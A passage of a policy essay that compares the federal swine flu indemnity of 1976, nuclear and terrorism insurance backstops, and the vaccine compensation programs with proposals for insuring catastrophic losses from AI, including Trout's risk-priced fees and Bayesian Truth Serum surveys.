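Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers disasters that private insurers could still cover with help from the law. Only the model's developer would be liable, and victims would not have to prove negligence. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap far above about $200 billion would mostly make developers cut back their work rather than take more care. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer so much cover. With little competition and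 customers required to buy insurance, the pool could afford to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) addresses losses too large for any such pool. It proposes that the federal government reimburse the developer, which would remain the defendant. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to participate and pay a fee for each training run. The proposal resembles the indemnification that Congress shelved in June 1976, with a compulsory fee added.

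The fee is meant to reflect the risk. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each disaster was. If the experts put the chance that a certain training run leads to a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the fee would be about the same.

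Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout proposes paying respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The main part of the payment depends on this score:

score for an answer = log(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

The method rewards opinions that turn out to be more common than people expected. If experts predict on average that 15 percent of them will call a disaster likely, and 30 percent do, that answer scores log(2), or about 0.69. The opposite answer, expected from 85 percent but given by 70 percent, scores about −0.19. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone who privately fears a disaster will expect that fear to be more common than the group predicts. If most others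 answer honestly, that person also expects to earn the most by answering honestly.

A developer facing a large fee might still lie. To address this, Trout would make the survey payments much larger or ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee, and would draw the great majority of respondents from independent experts. Trout would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. These measures might well produce honest answers, but honest experts can all make the same mistake, and for a disaster that has never happened there is no record to check their answers against. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

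Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear plants paid for federal indemnity because regulators set them by multiplying a plant's power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower its bill by running the plant more safely. Yet Trout's sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on the answer would charge careful and reckless developers the same for training runs of the same size. To avoid this, the survey would have to ask about each company's precautions.

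If safety research lowered everyone's fees, each developer would prefer its rivals to pay for the research. Trout would therefore use the fee revenue to match developers' contributions, under a formula called Quadratic Financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If only one developer contributes and gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favors research that several companies want, but it also gives them an incentive to contribute to each other's projects just to collect the match.

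Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against an existential disaster, since nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. For such a risk, the scheme is in effect a tax on dangerous training runs, and its only value is in changing what developers do before anything goes wrong.

### Nuclear power and terrorism as models

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered, phased federal backstop for AI losses too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made commercial nuclear power insurable. Under that law today, a reactor operator's own insurance pays first, and each large plant site has had to carry $500 million of it since January 2024. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in annual installments of at most about $25 million.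 With some 95 reactors, this second layer totals roughly $15 billion.

Liability stops at the sum of the two layers. Congress has promised to consider what else victims might need but has not committed to an amount. The operator's cover also protects its suppliers and contractors, so the same cover pays whoever the victims sue. In the early decades the federal government provided the second layer, indemnifying each operator for $500 million in return for the fees that Trout criticizes, but Congress later replaced this with the operators' shared liability.

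If the nuclear scheme were copied directly, an AI developer's insurer would pay first and all the leading developers would pay next, with the government covering some or all of the rest. The second layer suits AI less well because fewer companies would share the bill. The owners of 95 reactors can share $15 billion fairly comfortably, but five AI developers would each owe $3 billion. Even $15 billion may be far too little. Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage, which would cost each of the five $20 billion. They might have to raise the money just as customers were abandoning their products.

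The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 is another model. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which Trout and colleagues say froze construction and grounded aviation. The Act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing the cost. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, the program applies once insured losses across the industry pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the lines concerned. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, until combined payments by the government and insurers reach $100 billion for the year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, leaving the government to pay $400 million.

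In an AI version of the terrorism insurance program, victims would sue whichever company they held responsible, perhaps a hospital that used a model rather than the firm that built it. That company's insurer would pay first, and the government would reimburse it for most of its losses above a set amount. Developers would pay nothing beyond their ordinary premiums. If Congress kept the terrorism program's terms, insurers would pay nothing in advance for the federal backing, and the Treasury would recover money afterward through surcharges on business policies. This would probably keep AI cover on the market, including for the many businesses that only use AI, but nobody would have to estimate the risk beforehand.

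Trout argues that governments should charge in advance because they are exposed anyway. No government can credibly promise to refuse help to victims of a great disaster or to let a vital industry collapse, so taxpayers already carry the risk and collect nothing for it. Trout and colleagues add that insurers might withdraw suddenly after a first disaster, and that the resulting slowdown could turn $100 billion of damage into several trillion dollars of lost output. Both points are reasons to decide before a disaster who will pay, but neither determines how large the public share should be.

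### Keeping the loss within the industry

Developers could instead insure one another through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. The developer would remain the defendant, and the mutual would pay from its members' premiums and could ask members for more if the premiums ran out. Any damages beyond that would go unpaid unless the government covered them. Trout and colleagues list a mutual for leading developers among the institutions that might cover catastrophes, alongside catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

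Mutual insurance is appealing because members have a reason to watch one another. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by nuclear utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Trout describes how, after a utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator and brought about the dismissal of two top executives. AI developers might find this harder to imitate because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, whereas American utilities mostly served separate territories and lost little by showing one another their plants.

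The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely on the courts instead of a federal fund. When an AI system caused a smaller harm related to an uninsurable one, courts could add punitive damages, so that the developer paid for the larger risk while it could still pay. Trout objects that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that suitable smaller harms might be hard to find, and that juries would be guessing at how those harms relate to a catastrophe. Trout also suspects that developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The objection about guessing seems the most serious, although Trout's surveyed experts would also be guessing, if from better information.

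### Federal policy and the missing precedent

As of September 2026 the United States had no federal framework for insuring AI risks, according to CSIS, and the administration favored "light-touch" regulation of the industry. The closest thing to a national standard was a 2023 bulletin from the association of state insurance regulators, which covers only how insurers use AI themselves. The federal backstop was only a recommendation to Congress. CSIS would start with a cheaper measure, a national database of AI incidents, and have governments license independent bodies to check companies' safety claims. Both measures aim to make more AI risks insurable, which would leave less for the state to cover.

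The 1976 program appears to play no part in this debate. Trout's two 2024 papers never mention it and draw instead on nuclear power and terrorism insurance, and CSIS models its backstop on the laws for those same two fields. An appendix to the 1985 study *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* had already compared the Swine Flu Act with Price-Anderson, the nuclear liability law. Congress passed both laws because private insurers would not cover enough of the risk, but nuclear operators still pay for one another's accidents, whereas the vaccine makers owed nothing unless they were at fault.

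## Where the 1976 arrangement fits AI and where it does not

Many of the arguments about AI come from published work, but any lesson from 1976 is an inference. That inference depends on who sponsored the product, how large the losses could be, who could have prevented them, whether victims could prove the cause, and which side had the greater need for a deal.

### Who sponsored the risk

Congress took on the vaccine claims because the government had started, planned and run the program. It kept the takeover narrow, so Parke-Davis had to defend itself over an ordinary flu shot a patient got at a doctor's office that fall.

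Most AI products resemble that ordinary flu shot in that private firms decide what to build and customers choose whether to buy it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private technological risk when the technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good. Vaccination also protects people near the person vaccinated, but when a firm automates its billing, most of the benefit goes to the firm.

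The government is promoting AI heavily. On March 20, 2026, the White House released a policy framework that favors light regulation to protect innovation. According to The Fulcrum, the framework would also not hold developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools. By November, President Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. Kyrylenko (2026) opposed the idea in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, arguing that it would concentrate power in Washington.

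Promoting an industry is still very different from asking every citizen to take a particular product before winter. A government stake in an AI company would make little difference, since a shareholder ordinarily risks only what it invested. The stake would give the government a reason to rescue the company but no obligation to the people the company harmed.

Government purchases of AI can come much closer to the 1976 program. Suppose a federal agency commissions a model to decide disability claims, writes its instructions and gives applicants no human alternative. Applicants who are wrongly denied never chose the product, and the government should be liable to them, whatever it later recovers from the developer. Buying a writing assistant for an agency's own staff is not comparable. Government sponsorship therefore supports federal liability for particular public programs, but not for the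 whole AI industry.

### How large the loss could be

The insurers called the swine flu risk incalculable, and by the end of 1983 it had cost the government $73 million in damages. This is the best evidence for state cover. A government can spread a loss over all its taxpayers, so it doesn't need to know the odds precisely if it can afford the worst plausible outcome. If the vaccine had caused GBS a hundred times as often and the program had still run for eleven weeks, the bill at the same rate of payment would have been about $7 billion, which the Treasury could have paid.

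Nobody can put a similar ceiling on AI losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at $20 billion. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) warns of damages in the hundreds of billions, for instance if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed. The federal government could cover a loss of that size, though with difficulty, so the 1976 precedent is most useful here. Tran also considers harms that would exceed any single state's capacity, such as military AI systems starting or escalating a war. A federal promise to pay would be worth very little in those cases.

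In 1976, the government could also end the danger by telling clinics to stop giving the vaccine. An AI developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have already downloaded. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a bill that would make a developer that releases weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after the release. If the government took over such claims, it could not cut its losses short.

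### Who could have prevented it

The Swine Flu Act charged no fee based on risk and relied on the government's right of recourse to punish negligence. This probably did little to make manufacturers less careful. Nobody knew how the vaccine caused GBS, so it is hard to see what extra care Merck could have taken to prevent it. AI developers make many choices that affect the risk, such as how long to test a model and whether to delay its release, so moving their liability to the government could reduce caution more.

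The threat of recourse would also be weaker, because the government would have to prove negligence after the disaster, against a company the disaster might already have bankrupted.

Trout argues that developers may already be less careful because they expect a rescue, which economists call charity hazard. This effect requires a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry too important to let fail. Trout considers the first condition met until someone rules out the catastrophes that experts warn of, and the second more likely every year. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, suspects that investors may be counting on a bailout like those of 2008, and wants Congress to rule one out. But Schiff is concerned with failed investments, and a promise not to save shareholders would not settle what happens to injured people.

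Some evidence counts against the idea. Trout looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that government charity was quite limited, although the companies relied on public emergency services. A disaster might also bring harsh regulation instead of a bailout, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. A developer that expected this would have good reason to be careful.

The usual answer to charity hazard is to charge for the government's promise. Trout suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the risks, and a premium would turn an uncertain future cost into a bill they have to pay now. But governments have often set such prices badly. Trout cites federal flood insurance, which has had trouble with pricing, and the nuclear and terrorism programs, which charged essentially flat rates. There is evidence that the terrorism program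 made insurers less careful than similar programs in other rich countries did. However, both the nuclear and terrorism programs led companies to buy more private insurance, because they knew what the government would cover beyond it.

Safety conditions look more practical than a fee closely matched to risk, because an official can check whether a company ran a required test or reported an accident without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. The government would still have to inspect companies, since a federal agency would at first know as little as insurers do about how carefully they run their models.

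The timing of payment may matter too. Nuclear operators' shared liability, which dates from 1975, costs them nothing until an accident happens. Trout notes that they formed a mutual insurer and began policing one another effectively only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. But the accident itself may explain the change better than the premiums do.

### Whether victims could prove the cause

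GBS was unusually well suited to statistical proof. Doctors could diagnose it, most of the excess cases came within a few weeks of the shot, and most of the population had not taken the vaccine. Some AI harms have all of these features. Suppose a company updates the software in its driverless cars, and injury crashes rise from 2 to 5 per million miles on the same roads. The relative risk is 2.5. Under the formula from *Padgett*, the probability that the update caused any one of the later crashes is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 percent, which would satisfy a civil court. The cars' logs might make statistics unnecessary if they recorded that the software failed to brake.

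The formula depends heavily on the comparison group. Weil and colleagues report that American vehicle collisions cause roughly 5.2 million injuries and 40,000 deaths a year, mostly because of driver error. A driverless fleet could be much safer than human drivers and still injure someone through an obvious software fault. Its relative risk against human drivers would be below 1, so the formula would be useless even if the victim had a strong case.

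A medical chatbot is a harder case. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds one on an American model and spreads inaccurate health information. Suppose such a chatbot is slightly too reassuring about chest pain and, over several years, causes 2,000 more deaths from heart attacks among its users, raising the total from 20,000 to 22,000. The relative risk is 1.1, and the probability that the chatbot caused any one death is about 9 percent, so every family would lose in court.

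Even the figure of 1.1 would be hard to establish. A heart attack looks the same whatever delayed the patient, and there is no short period in which to look for extra deaths. People who never use chatbots may also differ from users in age and health. Saved conversations could help a family whose relative had asked about the fatal symptoms, but they would not show what the patient would have done without the chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's bill would spare victims of catastrophic harm from proving a defect, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm. For harms this diffuse, the government could charge developers for the estimated total harm and spend the money on health care, without identifying the victims.

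### Who needed the deal more

By August 1976 the manufacturers had a strong bargaining position because the president had announced the program in March without settling who would pay for injuries, and no other companies could supply the vaccine before winter. AI developers have less leverage because they already sell their products without federal protection, and one that stopped would lose customers to its rivals. A developer would have more leverage if public services came to depend on its model alone and it threatened to withdraw it. Insurers already have some leverage because their exclusions make businesses hesitate to use AI, and those businesses can press Congress for help. If insurers suddenly dropped AI after a first disaster, Congress would again have to negotiate in a hurry.

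AI companies are already seeking protection. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill limiting when people can sue developers over catastrophic harm (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). It covers harm such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that, to be protected, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer would keep its protection, whereas the Swine Flu Act let the government recover its money from a careless manufacturer.

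A government that acted early could ask for more than published reports. It could require inspections, prompt reporting of accidents, a minimum amount of private insurance and the power to suspend a dangerous model. Even in August 1976, with little time left, Congress obtained a ban on profits and a duty to cooperate. The government's position would be strongest if developers otherwise faced a strict liability law like the one the Future of Life Institute proposes, because they would have a reason to accept conditions in exchange for protection. The White House framework would give up part of that leverage by limiting liability for misuse without getting anything comparable in return. If Congress acted early, it would be guessing about the risks, so any protection should expire unless Congress renews it.

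### The no-fault program of 1986

When vaccine makers next threatened to leave the market, Congress set up a new program instead of reusing the Swine Flu Act. In the early 1980s, parents were suing over the whooping cough vaccine, and manufacturers were abandoning childhood vaccines. After more than three years of work, Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. The program shields manufacturers and the people who give the shots from most lawsuits, to prevent shortages (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

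*Balancing Consumer and Industry Interests in Public Health* (Rutkow, Maggy and colleagues, 2007) describes how the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program works. An injured person files a petition with the Court of Federal Claims, where an official called a special master decides it. A table lists the injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles, mumps and rubella shot. If the injury is on the table, the claimant does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can try to show another cause. Other claimants must prove causation, but no claimant has to prove fault. The table serves much the same purpose as Califano's ten-week rule for GBS, but has a clear legal basis.

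A tax of 75 cents a dose pays for injuries from vaccines given since October 1988. Payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, and there are no punitive damages. A claimant who rejects an award can still sue the manufacturer, but cannot recover damages for side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs the program. Its *Data & Statistics* (2026) shows that by August 1, 2026, the program had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310, or about half. It had spent about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees, and a decision took two to three years on average. The success rate is now much higher. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,452 successful petitions among the 1,713 decided between June 2024 and November 2025, or about 85 percent. Some of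 the people compensated may not have been injured by a vaccine, since many cases end in settlements that leave the cause open.

A tax-funded compensation program like the one for vaccines could suit AI harms that are common enough to list and easy to recognize, such as certain driverless-car injuries. Funding it would be harder. Since 2006 the vaccine program has compensated about two people per million doses, with awards averaging about $310,000. That is roughly 60 cents a dose, most of the 75-cent tax. If a chatbot injured two users per million conversations and the awards were similar, the tax would have to be about 60 cents a conversation, which would probably end free chatbots. A flat tax would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount, and a fund built for a steady flow of individual claims could not pay for a $100 billion disaster.

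### The emergency program

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a different law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. It protects the makers and providers of vaccines, drugs and other emergency countermeasures from most lawsuits. Injured people can instead seek compensation through the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. According to GAO, they must file within a year of receiving the product and document that it directly caused a serious injury or death. The program received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 pandemic-related claims.

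Very few claimants succeed. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) records 8,004 decisions by June 1, 2026, of which 149, or fewer than 2 percent, found the claimant eligible. Only 90 people had received money, and 6,756 claims were still pending. Nearly three-quarters of the rejections were for missing a deadline or not sending medical records, though some of the rejected claims may have been weak. The program turned down 1,682 people because they had not proved the cause or had no covered injury.

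The payments can also be small. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (2026), a post on The Vaccine Court, a blog that follows the program, reports four new awards in the June figures, totaling $392,678.84. One was a death benefit of $370,376, and the other three totaled about $22,000. The program covers only unreimbursed medical costs, lost income and death benefits. HRSA (2026) lists several people who developed GBS after the 2009 swine flu vaccine and qualified for compensation, but received nothing because they had no eligible expenses.

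In July 2026 the health department planned to propose a table of injuries that the federal compensation program would presume COVID-19 countermeasures had caused, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. It scheduled the proposal for November, almost six years after the first COVID-19 vaccinations.

The government might want to give AI companies similar protection, for example if it asked them to install AI agents on hospital networks during a wave of cyberattacks. It would then be the sponsor, as in 1976, and the case for shielding the companies would be fairly strong. But people who lost their right to sue could end up with almost nothing if they faced the countermeasures program's deadline and standard of proof. Records would also be harder to get, because a patient harmed by an AI agent would need logs held by the hospital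 or the developer, whereas a vaccine claimant can ask a doctor. Congress could make handing over those logs a condition of protection.
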